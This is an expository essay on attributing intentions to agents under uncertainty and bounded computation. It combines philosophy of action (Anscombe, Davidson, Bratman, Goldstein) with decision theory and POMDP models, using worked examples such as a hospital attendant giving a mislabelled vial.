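# Attributing intention to agents with imperfect information and limited computation

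## What it means to say an agent acts towards an outcome

Attributing an intention to an agent means judging what its action was meant to achieve, as courts do with defendants. This is easiest when the agent knew the state of the world and what each option would lead to, because the result of the action is then a fair guide to its aim. Most agents see only part of the world, hold some false beliefs and have limited time to think, so what they bring about can be very different from what they intended. Philosophers of action have studied this problem for decades, and computer scientists have more recently begun to study it in artificial agents.

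Suppose a hospital attendant can give a patient a vial or withhold it. Half of all vials hold medicine and the other half hold poison that looks the same. Each vial has a label that is correct 90% of the time, whichever liquid is inside. Medicine always saves the patient, poison always kills them, and a patient who gets nothing dies with probability 0.6. The attendant gives the patient a vial labelled "medicine", but it holds poison and the patient dies.

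Before reading the label, the attendant's credence (degree of belief, between 0 and 1) that the vial holds medicine is 0.5. In a hundred such vials, 50 hold medicine, and 45 of those are labeled "medicine". The other 50 hold poison, and 5 of those carry the same label. So 45 of the 50 vials labeled "medicine" hold medicine, and the attendant's credence after reading the label is 0.9. The attendant therefore saw a 0.9 chance of survival from giving the vial and a 0.4 chance from withholding it, but the vial held poison, so giving it meant certain death.

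The attendant therefore took the option that made death most likely, while believing on good grounds that it made death least likely. Most people will say the attendant acted towards recovery, and they are right. But nobody could work that out from the hand movement and the death alone, because it depends on what the attendant had read, believed and wanted.

### Three uses of "intention"

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with three uses of the word. On the morning of the round, the attendant intends to treat the patient later that day, which is an intention for the future. At the cabinet, the attendant takes down the vial with the intention of curing the patient, which is an intention with which someone acts. The attendant hands the vial over intentionally, rather than by a slip of the fingers, which is an intentional action. These uses don't always apply together.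 A person can intend to review a book without having opened it, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), and a person can do something intentionally with no further aim.

"Acting towards an outcome" describes the intention with which someone acts. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same phrase when they ask whether a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian acted towards making the collision happen. They define intention narrowly, as the state of the world that the agent plans towards.

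Anscombe characterized intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it is a request for a reason for acting. The question does not apply when the agent can answer "I did not know I was doing that". An action has many true descriptions, and the agent may know it under some but not others. The attendant who handed over the vial was also giving a patient poison. Asked "Why are you handing him that vial?", the attendant can reply "To cure him". Asked "Why are you poisoning him?", the attendant can only say "I didn't know I was". The same act was therefore intentional as handing over a vial but not as poisoning. What an agent does intentionally thus depends on what it knows it is doing.

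### Ends, means and side effects

An end is an outcome the agent wants for its own sake, and a means is an outcome it wants because it leads to the end. Both are intended, meaning that the agent chose the action partly because it expected them to occur. A side effect is an outcome the agent causes, foreseen or not, that was not part of why it acted. For the attendant, the patient's recovery is the end and getting the liquid into the patient is the means. The bitter taste and the death are both side effects, though the attendant confidently foresaw the taste and gave the death only a one-in-ten chance. The death would be a means if the attendant were an heir who knew the vial held poison and wanted the estate, and an end if the attendant were a sworn enemy who knew the same.

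Anscombe worked with a man at a pump. He moves his arm, and so pumps water, and so fills the supply of a house, and so poisons the people in it, because the water is bad. Where he means to poison them, the descriptions form a series in which each later one gives an intention in the action as the earlier ones describe it. She then supposes that he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. That reply, in her view, falls outside the range of answers that mark an action as intentional, though she also asks whether a man can settle his intentions just by announcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a different verdict on a paid pumper who learns of the poison and carries on: he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. The disagreement is over how far the adverb "intentionally" stretches. Neither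 verdict makes the poisoning part of why he pumps, so "intended outcome" is the safer term for what an agent acted towards. (Lawyers keep a separate category, oblique intent, for side effects the agent foresaw as practically certain.)

Anscombe remarked that someone who does one thing so that another may happen cannot keep that intention while accepting "if you do this, that won't happen". We can use this as a test. If the attendant at the bedside comes to believe "if you give him that, he won't recover", the attendant must stop or give up the idea of curing the patient with this vial. Believing "if you give him that, he won't die" changes nothing for the attendant. The heir, who wants the patient dead, could carry on after accepting the first statement but not the second.

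The test depends on what the agent accepts, so a false belief can support an intention as well as a true one can. Donald Davidson's 1963 account of acting for a reason has the same feature. In his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attendant favours curing the patient and believes that handing over this vial will do so. Together, these explain why the attendant hands it over, even though the belief is false.

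### The vial as a decision problem

Formal work on intention needs an exact statement of what the agent could do, see and expect, and decision theory supplies the vocabulary. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

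If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, an attendant with a credence of 0.9 that the vial contains medicine assigns an expected utility of 0.9 to giving it and 0.4 to withholding it. If the utilities are reversed, giving it has an expected utility of 0.1 and withholding it 0.6. An attendant with this credence who wanted the patient dead would therefore have withheld the vial. This is a strong reason to deny that the attendant acted towards the death, and it does not depend on what the vial actually contained.

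The probabilities in the sum are the agent's own, so even perfect rationality does not require omniscience, as Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). The attendant killed the patient despite choosing as well as anyone could on that evidence.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each situation it can distinguish. The attendant can distinguish two situations, one for each label, and has two actions in each, so there are four possible policies.

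| Policy | Label reads "medicine" | Label reads "poison" | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the label | give | withhold | 0.65 |
| Always give | give | give | 0.50 |
| Never give | withhold | withhold | 0.40 |
| Defy the label | withhold | give | 0.25 |

Following the label is the best of these, but an attendant who follows it will still hand over poison in 5 cases out of 100, as happened with the patient in the example.

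*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the standard model of such problems. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a) for the expected immediate reward. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent always knows the present state. For the vial, the states are "patient waiting, vial holds medicine", "patient waiting, vial holds poison", "recovered" and "dead". Giving poison leads to "dead" with probability 1, and withholding either liquid leads there with probability 0.6. An attendant who could see the state would give medicine and withhold poison, and 70% of patients would live.

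The real attendant sees a label, which is a signal about the state of the world but not the state itself. This is called partial observability. The partially observable version of the model adds a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. Here the observations are the two labels, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Under the best policy, imperfect labels reduce survival from 70% to 65%.

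An agent in this position can act on a belief state, its probability distribution over the possible states. After each action and observation it revises the old distribution b into a new one b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum runs over the old states s. Reading a label does not change the vial, so for medicine the sum is the old credence, 0.5. The numerator is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and dividing it by 0.5, the chance of seeing a "medicine" label, gives a new credence of 0.9, as before. We can use the same rule to check whether the attendant should have looked further. If a second, independent label of the same quality had agreed with the first, credence in medicine would have risen to about 0.99. If it had disagreed, credence would have fallen to 0.5, and giving the vial would still have been better than withholding it, because the break-even point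 is 0.4. The second label could not have changed the choice, so the attendant lost nothing by not seeking it.

An agent can sometimes do better by checking again before it acts. In the best-known example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands before two doors, one hiding a reward worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. It can listen first, with a penalty of 1 each time, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. If it starts out completely uncertain, the best long-run policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door. By then its credence that it has located the tiger correctly is about 0.97, so it opens the tiger's door roughly 3 times in 100. It would be absurd to say that the agent was looking for a tiger in those cases.

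### Who is ignorant of what

Few real problems have only four policies to compare. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and that a player's rough methods can cut those worth examining to fewer than a hundred. He wanted a theory of rational choice that fitted the information and computing power organisms actually have, an idea that became known as bounded rationality. The narrower sense that matters for attributing intention is choice limited by the agent's time, memory or computation. Simon's choosers consider only some of their options and settle for an outcome that is good enough. Russell and Subramanian defined a stricter standard, under which an agent is bounded-optimal when its program does at least as well, on average over the environments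 it faces, as any other program its machine could run. A perfectly rational agent has to match the best conceivable responses, including ones no program could compute in time. For example, a chess program that searches every line to the end picks excellent moves but runs out of time and loses.

Simon's definition covers limits of knowledge as well as limits of computation, and the two call for different remedies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A person who must bet on a remote digit of pi already knows enough to work it out, but the computation may cost more than the prize. Similarly, suppose each vial carried a very long number instead of a label, and the number was prime if and only if the vial held medicine. The attendant at the bedside would have all the information needed for certainty but, without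 time to test the number, would still assign a probability of 0.5 to the vial holding medicine. More time would help this attendant, whereas the attendant with the misleading label needed a better label.

The assessor, the person or procedure that attributes the intention, may also lack a different kind of information, namely what the agent is aiming at. Suppose a second attendant wants the patient dead and wrongly believes that the hospital swaps its labels. On reading "medicine", this attendant has a credence of 0.9 that the vial contains poison, and gives it for that reason. An onlooker sees the same label, movement and death as before, so these observations can't distinguish the two attendants' aims, although each attendant knows their own.

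Cano Córdoba and colleagues list reasons why an artificial agent may fall short of the best plan for its goal, including imprecise sensors, limited resources for computing a policy and inaccurate models of other agents. They conclude that the agent's uncertainty makes the assessment uncertain as well. Often it does, but either can be uncertain without the other. The first attendant was only 90% sure that the vial held medicine, yet an assessor who knew the attendant's training, wishes and reading of the label could be sure that the attendant meant to cure. The assessor has to distinguish the attendant's subjective model, in which the vial is probably medicine, from the objective model, in which it is poison. Anyone who infers the aim from the objective model alone will find that the attendant picked the deadliest option available, and may conclude that the attendant meant to kill.

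### An inner state, or a way of predicting behaviour

The standard view among philosophers of action is now that intention is a state of mind that explains what the agent does. In Michael Bratman's version, intentions are plans that control the agent's conduct. The agent tends not to reconsider these plans and reasons further about the means to carry them out. On this view, whether the attendant intends to cure is a psychological fact, even if nobody can find it out.

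Some philosophers who draw on Anscombe reject this. Michael Thompson holds that to intend to do something is to be already in progress towards doing it intentionally, however slightly. Agents who make mistakes are a problem for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a walker who intends to go home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn, and the attendant holding a vial of poison is in the same position. Thompson can reply that the progress may be very faint, but it is hard to see what could make handing over poison progress towards a cure, other than the attendant's beliefs about the situation.

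Daniel Dennett argues in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that something is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to explain and predict its behaviour. The opponent of a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from its physics (the physical stance) or its program (the design stance), but in practice does better to ask which move would be most rational given the computer's goals and information, including any misinformation (the intentional stance). *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the procedure: treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, work out what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to further those wants in the light of those beliefs. Dennett counts anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively as a believer in the fullest sense. He holds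 that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that people can discern it only by using this method.

An attendant who wanted the patient to live and trusted the label would have given the vial labelled "medicine", as this one did, but would have withheld a vial labelled "poison" and stopped at a shouted warning. An attendant who wanted the patient dead and trusted the label would have withheld the "medicine" vial, so the method clearly supports the first attribution. It must also explain how the attendant came to believe falsely that the vial held medicine, and Dennett expects such explanations to consist mostly of true beliefs. Here, those are that the label reads "medicine" and that most labels are right.

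The two approaches disagree when rival attributions predict equally well. A believer in inner states will say that one of them is true even if nobody can tell which, while for Dennett only predictive success could confirm either. He also noticed that when a prediction fails, people first revise what they think the agent knew or wanted, and question its rationality only later. This is sensible, but it lets an assessor explain almost any act by supplying a convenient belief, such as the attendant's belief that the labels are swapped. Dennett accepted that attributions of belief and desire depend on each other, and based them on evident needs, regularities of behaviour and an assumption of good design. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) develops a related formal account, in which the agent's beliefs must be consistent but need not be correct. Dennett's method is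 least helpful when the agent has limited powers of inference, like the attendant with a very long number to test and a patient waiting. He begins from perfect rationality and revises downward, and in *True Believers* he sets finite inference aside as a particularly knotty problem of interpretation.

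## Whether one can intend what one does not expect to achieve

The attendant who gave the vial labelled "medicine" expected the patient to recover, but people often act on much worse odds. Suppose another patient will certainly die without treatment, and the only vial left is labelled "poison". This time, labels are right 95% of the time. Half of all vials still hold medicine, so the attendant's credence that this one does is 0.05. The attendant gives it because a 5% chance of survival is better than none.

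The attendant is trying to cure the patient but expects the patient to die. Whether the attendant also intends a cure depends on the belief condition, the thesis that intending to do something requires believing, to some degree, that one will do it. A strong version of this condition causes a problem when assessing harmful agents, because a poisoner who thought a dose had a 5% chance of killing could truthfully say that he never intended a death.

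### How much belief intending might require

The philosophers Paul Grice, Gilbert Harman and David Velleman all held that someone who intends to do something believes they will do it. In 1971, Grice even required the agent to be sure of it. Harman came to see an intention as a belief about one's own conduct that can guide action through practical reasoning. Velleman described an intention as an expectation that fulfils itself because the agent wants it fulfilled.

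Such a belief needs some support, and an agent that is still deciding has little evidence of what it will do. Grice thought that believing without evidence would make every decision wishful thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that agents infer what they will do from the state of their own will and what they know of their abilities. Harman and Velleman let the agent form the belief before it has evidence, provided it knows that the belief will be true once formed. Neither account helps the attendant, because resolve cannot make a cure likely when the vial is probably poison.

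Weaker versions require a credence instead of a full belief. David Pears required only that the agent think its intention gives the action some probability, since people can intend to do things they consider extremely difficult, such as climbing Everest. Kieran Setiya requires the agent to be more confident of doing the thing than it would otherwise be. In *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, Alonso (2020) considers three thresholds. The lowest is any credence above zero, which would satisfy Pears. The strictest is above 0.5, and the moderate one is above 0.33, because philosophers often treat credences between 0.33 and 0.66 as suspending judgement. The attendant's credence of 0.05 passes only the lowest of these thresholds. It also passes Setiya's test, because without the decision to treat, the attendant's credence in curing the patient would be zero.

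Donald Davidson's *Intending* (1978) requires even less. An agent cannot intend what it believes to be impossible, but it can intend an action however unlikely it thinks success is. Davidson took an intention to be a judgement that an action is desirable in the light of all the agent's reasons, and Speaks (2009), in *Davidson on pure intending*, quotes his proviso that the action is "something I think I can do". Davidson later agreed with Pears that anyone who intends an action gives it a credence above zero. Alonso explains that they still disagreed about whether that credence is part of the intention (Pears) or a precondition for having one (Davidson). An assessor can ignore this difference, since both philosophers would attribute the same intentions.

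In *Impossible Doings* (1992), Kirk Ludwig argues that people can intend even what they believe to be impossible. He defended this view in *Trying the Impossible* (1995) against Fred Adams, who asked what would then make something an attempt at one thing rather than another. Adams objected that if belief sets no limit on trying, a man could try to fly across the Atlantic by typing an abstract.

More ordinary cases make Ludwig's thesis attractive. A driver is sure that the battery is dead, turns the key because a passenger begs him to, and hears the engine start. Turning a key is the normal way to start a car, so his attempt is directed at that result in a way that the typist's is not. But if he gave the engine some tiny chance of starting, he did not quite believe that starting it was impossible, and Davidson would allow the intention. If he gave it no chance, he turned the key to quiet the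 passenger and would have done the same with no engine under the bonnet, so starting the car was no part of why he acted. Anscombe describes a harder case, in which a man is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture and is still determined not to. He expects to fail, which counts against requiring full belief that one will succeed. But he need not think that holding out is impossible, so the case is compatible with Davidson's condition.

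### Grice's odd sentence

Grice's evidence for the strong condition was that "I intend to do it, but I might not" is a peculiar thing to say. His argument runs as follows:

1. The sentence sounds wrong when someone sincerely asserts it.
2. The two halves do not contradict each other as descriptions of the world, because people often intend things and then fail to do them. The fault must lie in the combination of attitudes that the speaker expresses.
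3. If intending includes being sure, the speaker expresses certainty in the first half and withdraws it in the second, much as in "It is raining, but it might not be".
4. Nothing else explains the peculiarity as well.
5. Intending therefore includes being sure.

Anscombe observed that people normally express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like a prediction. This suggests that intending to do something involves expecting to do it.

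The fourth step is the weak one. People usually announce their intentions so that others can rely on them. Someone who says "I intend to be at the meeting" invites the hearer to count on it, and by adding "but I might not" the speaker withdraws the invitation. The combined sentence would therefore sound odd even if intending involved no belief. Davidson favoured this kind of pragmatic explanation, in which the fault lies in what the speaker does with the words.

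Two comparisons support the view that someone can intend to do something without being sure of doing it. "She intends to finish by Friday, though she doubts she will manage it" sounds fine, but if intending included being sure, the sentence would describe her as both certain and doubtful. The first-person version can sound odd, but the oddity fades when the speaker isn't offering an assurance. A patient can tell a doctor "I intend to stop drinking, but I might not manage it" without confusing anyone.

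Another of Davidson's arguments against treating an intention as a belief is that people have different reasons for the two. In an example from Speaks, someone's reason for intending to get up early is that they have a seminar to prepare, while their reason for believing they will is that their alarm clock is reliable. This counts against the claim that an intention is only a belief, but intending might still include a belief along with other things.

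### The carbon copier

Davidson's best-known example is a man who presses hard as he writes in order to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the pressure is reaching the last sheet. If it is, Davidson held, the man is making ten copies intentionally. Davidson first used the case to deny that people must know what they are intentionally doing. Alonso extends it to the future, holding that the man can intend today to make ten copies tomorrow despite having the same doubts.

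Suppose the man's credence that all ten copies will be legible is 0.4. If intending requires full belief, or even a credence above 0.5, he doesn't intend to make ten copies. He meets the 0.33 threshold and the weaker conditions of Pears and Davidson, and Ludwig sets no such condition. Now suppose the paper is thicker and his credence falls to 0.2, below the threshold. He still presses just as hard, checks the bottom sheet, and is disappointed to find it blank. Nothing in his conduct suggests that he has stopped intending to make ten copies, which is a good reason to reject any threshold much above zero.

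Harman and Velleman reply that the man intends only to *try* to make ten copies, and he fully believes that he will try. Pears and McCann object that someone who tries and fails does not seem to have acted as he intended. If the copier intended only to try, he has done everything he intended even when the tenth sheet is blank, and few people would say that he has. The reply also fails for people who doubt that they will even try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to post their bills on the way to work but knows how forgetful they are.

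A defender could answer that the blank sheet frustrates the copier's goal, not his intention. That may be a fair use of the words, but the assessor then has to ask about the goal, because the man pressed so hard to get ten copies.

Michael Thompson's view that intending is a kind of progress suggests another way to defend the condition. A person can be crossing a road even if a car is about to stop them halfway. In the same sense, the copier may know that he is making ten copies even if he is unsure that they are all going through the first time. This defense works best when the agent can correct a failure, for example by going over the faint sheets again. It is harder to apply to copies the copier will make tomorrow, and it does not help in the case of the attendant, who has one vial and one patient and so cannot try again.

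### What the weaker condition cannot explain

Philosophers wanted a belief condition on intention partly because they hoped it would explain how intentions help people plan and why some combinations of intentions are irrational. Alonso argues that most of this explanatory power is lost when credence replaces belief, even if Pears and Setiya are right that intending involves some credence.

Someone who intends to visit New York next weekend might therefore plan to walk in Central Park and have dinner with an old friend, who moves a Sunday run to fit. If intending the visit includes believing that it will happen, these further plans can be based on that belief. But if the visitor's credence in being in New York is only 0.4, their credence in not being there is 0.6. Other things being equal, they should then be more willing to make plans for being at home, such as mending the garage door, than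 plans for New York.

The visitor may value the two outcomes differently. If the dinner is worth 10 to them and repairing the garage door is worth 4, planning the dinner has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, and planning the repair has one of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Alonso considers a defence of this kind and finds that it changes the explanation, which now depends largely on the visitor's values, and these are not part of the intention. Once the visitor starts planning the dinner, they also treat being in New York as settled for that purpose, which is an all-or-nothing attitude, unlike a credence of 0.4. And some planners may not have made the necessary evaluations or drawn the right inference from them. Alonso prefers to drop the belief condition and say that planners *rely* on their success, which they can do without believing that they will succeed.

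Pears's version also weakens the explanation of why it seems irrational to intend to visit New York while believing that one won't go. If intending to go includes believing that one will, the two beliefs contradict each other. On Pears's version, someone with a credence of 0.3 in going has a credence of 0.7 in not going, which may be high enough to count as believing that they won't go. They could then rationally intend to go while believing that they won't.

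Means and ends raise a similar problem. A traveller who believes they will go, and that they will go only if they buy a ticket, ought to believe they will buy one. But if their credence is 0.4 that they will go and 0.9 that they will go only if they buy a ticket, the laws of probability require only that their credence in buying one be at least 0.3.

These are serious problems for a theory of how intentions organise a life, but they matter less for working out what an agent was aiming at on one occasion. Although the attendant has made no plans that depend on the patient's recovery, the attendant gave the vial because it might cure the patient.

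*Uncertainty and Intention* (Lennertz, 2023) raises the same choice with an everyday example. On a free Sunday, someone whose roommate says the eggs have run out replies, "I will go to the store today." This directly expresses a belief, but the roommate can also infer an intention, because going to the store is under the speaker's control and would get them eggs. On a busier Friday, the speaker says instead, "I will *probably* go to the store today." This directly expresses a high credence rather than a belief. It still seems to convey something like an intention, since it would be irrational for the speaker to lend out their car for the whole day if they needed it to get to the store.

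Lennertz sets aside some other readings of the Friday speaker's remark. The speaker might be predicting an intention they don't yet have, like someone who expects to want snacks after a few drinks. Or the intention might be conditional on the store staying open until nine. In the ordinary Friday case, the speaker plausibly has either a normal intention without the belief that they will go, or a partial intention that does not commit them to going. So, as *Uncertainty and Intention* concludes, at least one of two popular theses is false: that intending implies believing one will act, and that intending implies a commitment to act.

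The argument works only if "probably" expresses less than belief. A philosopher who counts any credence above one half as a belief can say that the Friday speaker does believe they will go. We also learn little from the example about intending unlikely outcomes, because nobody would say "I will probably cure him" when the chance of a cure is 5%.

### Two targets, only one of which can be hit

An agent that doubts one plan will often start a second, and sometimes the two cannot both succeed. Bratman used such a case against what he called the Simple View, that anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous person plays two video games at once, guiding a missile towards a target in each. The games are linked so that the player cannot hit both targets, and the player knows this. Because each target is hard to hit, the player goes for both, and hits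 target 1.

The player hit target 1 intentionally, through skill and effort. If the Simple View is true, the player intended to hit it. The player had the same attitude to target 2, so must have intended to hit that too. But Bratman holds that a rational agent's intentions must be consistent with each other and with its beliefs, and this player believes that hitting both targets is impossible. The Simple View thus implies that the player was irrational, when going for both targets was a sensible way to play. Bratman concludes that the Simple View is false. The player intends to *try* to hit each target, and can carry out both attempts. The player has a weaker attitude towards the hits themselves, a desire that guides the player's movements, which Bratman calls endeavouring.

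Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states of mind. Bratman has to say that "with the intention of hitting target 1" is ambiguous, since it sometimes reports an intention to hit the target and sometimes only an endeavour. A theory meant to explain what the uses of "intention" have in common must then account for an extra state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler alternative, which keeps the Simple View and identifies the guiding desire with the intention. On this alternative, good reasons can outweigh the demand for consistency among intentions, as they do when an agent pursues two incompatible goals in the hope of achieving one.

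The player can have intended both hits only if the demand for consistency has exceptions. Whether or not it does, the player steered each missile by looking at its target and would have corrected any drift, so an assessor can say that the player acted towards both hits.

### Partial intentions and the overdue books

Richard Holton proposed in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008) that agents with divided plans have partial intentions. In one of his examples, someone who has to clear a fallen tree keeps several methods open because none is sure to work. Archer's *Do We Need Partial Intentions?* closely examines another of his examples, about overdue library books. The borrower will lose borrowing privileges unless they return or renew the books today. They could drop the books off on the way home from a seminar, but they will probably be deep in thought and cycle straight past. They could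 instead renew the books online, but they would need their laptop and a password that is somewhere on their desk at home. They leave for the seminar with both the books and the laptop.

A good account has to explain why the borrower is not irrational in having both plans, though returning the books rules out renewing them, and why it would be irrational, with both plans in place, to leave the books or the laptop behind. Archer shows how hard it is to explain both. If the borrower has two full intentions, they conflict. A single intention to return or renew the books avoids the conflict, but then the borrower doesn't need to carry the books, because renewing them would be enough.

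Archer also rejects the suggestion that the borrower intends to return the books, and to renew them if they are not returned. "If not returned, then renewed" is logically equivalent to "returned or renewed", which the plan to return the books already satisfies, so Archer sees no pressure to bring the laptop. But a conditional intention requires the agent to prepare for the condition. Someone who intends to put up an umbrella if it rains has to bring the umbrella, even though a dry day would also make "if it rains, I put up my umbrella" true. The difficulty with the suggestion is instead the unconditional intention to return the books, which the borrower thinks they will probably forget to do.

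Holton answers that the borrower partially intends each action. He defines an intention as partial when the agent has one or more alternative intentions designed to achieve the same end. Someone can have partial beliefs that cannot both be true, such as a credence of 0.45 in rain and 0.55 in no rain, and Holton thinks we should likewise allow partial intentions that cannot all be achieved. Partial intentions still require the agent to take the necessary means, which is why both objects go in the bag.

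Archer replies that this describes when people have partial intentions without saying what a partial intention is. Archer also doubts that a state could be subject to the demand for means but exempt from the demand for consistency. Archer's alternative is close to Bratman's. The borrower fully intends to keep their borrowing privileges and intends to make two compatible attempts to do so. Archer defines trying as doing everything in one's power that one believes necessary. A bidder with $500 in her purse who lets a vase go at $350 has stopped trying to buy it. So intending to try to return the books is enough to require the borrower to pack them.

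Holton had anticipated this. He pointed out that the library isn't under siege, and that a borrower who cycles home with the books still in the bag hasn't even tried to return them. Archer answers that forgetfulness can be as much of an obstacle as an army, and that a person can intend to try and then fail to try, just as a stroke can prevent someone from kicking a ball they had decided to kick. Both answers are reasonable, but the second fits badly with Archer's claim that packing the books already counts as trying to return them, which implies that the forgetful borrower did try.

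### Twenty cathedrals

When an agent has only two plans, it can sound natural to say that she "intends only to try" each one. *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein 2016) describes a case with twenty plans. Susan is planning a trip to Europe and would like to visit twenty cathedrals, but she can afford the entrance fees for only nineteen. She also knows that cathedrals close for special events and transport workers go on strike, and is confident that at least one visit will fall through. So she plans every visit in detail and intends to skip at least one. It would be strange to say that she doesn't intend to visit any of them.

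Susan seems rational, yet she can't satisfy two plausible rules at once. The first, which Goldstein calls Agglomeration, is that someone who intends each of several things ought to intend all of them together. The second, Noncontradiction, is that nobody ought to intend something and also intend its opposite. Under Agglomeration, Susan ought to intend to make all twenty visits, which contradicts her intention to skip one. The puzzle is named after the preface paradox, an older paradox about belief in which a historian believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that at least one must be wrong.

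In a second case, Sam makes a hundred carefully considered resolutions for the year, and a demon who knows everything tells her that at least one would be a disaster. It offers to thwart that one without telling her which it is. She accepts, so she intends each action but also intends that one of them not happen. Susan can't intend the whole set because she knows that carrying it out is impossible, while Sam can't because she thinks that carrying it out would be bad for her.

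Goldstein's solution is that intentions come in degrees, and that a rational agent's degrees of intention obey the laws of probability. No degree is below 0, a logical truth gets 1, and the degree for "A or B" is the sum of the degrees for A and B when they exclude each other. Someone intends an action outright when the degree is high enough. If an agent knows it can't do all of *n* actions, it follows that its degrees of intention for them can average at most (*n* − 1)/*n*. This limit is 0.95 for twenty cathedrals, so Susan can strongly intend every visit, but only 0.5 for two targets. This explains why twenty plans that can't all succeed can each feel like an intention, when two such plans do not.

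Goldstein offers two arguments for applying the laws of probability to degrees of intention. In one, he follows Bratman in saying that someone who intends to do something tends to do it, to look for means to it and not to reconsider it. He takes the degree of an intention to be a weighted sum of these tendencies, each measured by the proportion of possible cases in which it shows itself. He argues that each of a rational agent's tendencies behaves like a probability, so their weighted sum does too.

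The other argument compares degrees of intention with an ideal, which is 1 for actions that happen in the best possible world and 0 for actions that don't. Suppose someone intends to go to the store to degree 0.7 and intends to stay away to degree 0.7. Goldstein squares the differences from the ideal and adds them up. The total is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 whether or not the best world includes the trip. If both degrees were 0.5, the total would be 0.50 either way, which is closer to the ideal.

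This assumes that intentions should match the ideal instead of helping to bring it about. Goldstein defends the assumption with a puzzle from Gregory Kavka, in which a billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. The billionaire pays before the time for drinking, and the person can keep the money without drinking. If we judged intentions by their results, intending to drink would be ideal. Most people find it irrational, and the assumption explains why. In the best world the person gets the money and doesn't drink, so an intention to drink doesn't match it.

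### The library plans in numbers

Suppose the borrower has a 0.4 chance of remembering to return the books and, if they forget, a 0.75 chance of finding the password at home and renewing the books online. If they carry both the books and the laptop, their chance of renewing is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and their chance of keeping their privileges is 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85. That chance would be 0.75 if they carried only the laptop and went straight home to renew, and 0.4 if they carried only the books. The books therefore add 10 percentage points and the laptop adds 45, so it makes sense to carry both unless the bag is very heavy.

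The table shows what the borrower can rationally intend on each account, if their credences equal these chances. For the belief conditions, "yes" means only that the condition allows the intention.

| Account | Return the books (0.40) | Renew them online (0.45) | Keep borrowing privileges (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full belief, taken as a credence of at least 0.8 | no | no | yes |
| Credence above 0.5 | no | no | yes |
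| Credence above 0.33 | yes | yes | yes |
| Pears, Davidson | yes | yes | yes |
| Bratman, Archer | only to try | only to try | yes |
| Holton | partially | partially | yes |
| Goldstein, with a threshold of 0.8 | to degree 0.40 | to degree 0.45 | yes, to degree 0.85 |

The accounts differ about the two routes to the end, but not about the end itself. The weak belief conditions allow the borrower to intend both routes, but they do not explain how someone can rationally intend two things while knowing that one rules out the other. A supporter of these conditions would have to add that the requirement that intentions be consistent can be outweighed, or appeal to partial intentions.

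The last row assumes that the borrower's degrees of intention equal their chances of success, which Goldstein does not require. But he does require the degrees for the two routes to add up to the degree for "return or renew", as they do here. Intending each route to degree 0.8 would make the total 1.6, which is impossible. Goldstein also could not let the borrower intend both routes outright by lowering the threshold to, say, 0.35, because the borrower's degree of intention for *not* returning the books would be 0.6. The borrower would then intend both to return the books and not to return them, and Goldstein keeps the rule against that.

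The arithmetic also supports a more radical suggestion that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, that intentions have no special rules of consistency and there are only reasons for acting in one way or another. The percentages show why the borrower should pack both the books and the laptop, without settling which of the two actions the borrower intends.

### Pursuing an outcome at 5% odds

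The attendant with the vial labelled "poison" has one plan and a credence of 0.05 that it will work. Grice, Harman and Velleman would deny that the attendant intends to cure the patient and would say that, at most, the attendant intends to try. Requiring a credence of at least 0.33 or 0.5 for intention would also rule out an intention to cure. Pears and Setiya can accept that the attendant has this intention, as can Davidson, because expecting to fail is different from thinking success impossible. Ludwig could accept it even if the attendant's credence were zero.

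Bratman distinguishes giving failure a high probability from believing that one will fail. Such a belief puts a person in a position to plan on failing. On his view, an attendant who thinks a cure unlikely but has left open whether the patient will be cured can intend a cure, while one who is already making arrangements for the patient's death is planning on failure and can rationally intend only to try.

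Under Holton's definition, surprisingly, whether an intention is partial depends on how many plans the agent has, not on how likely each one is to work. The attendant has no alternative plan, so the intention to cure with this vial, if it is an intention at all, is not partial. If the attendant had a second, equally doubtful vial to try in case the first had no effect, the same intention would be partial, even though the first vial would be just as likely to work as before.

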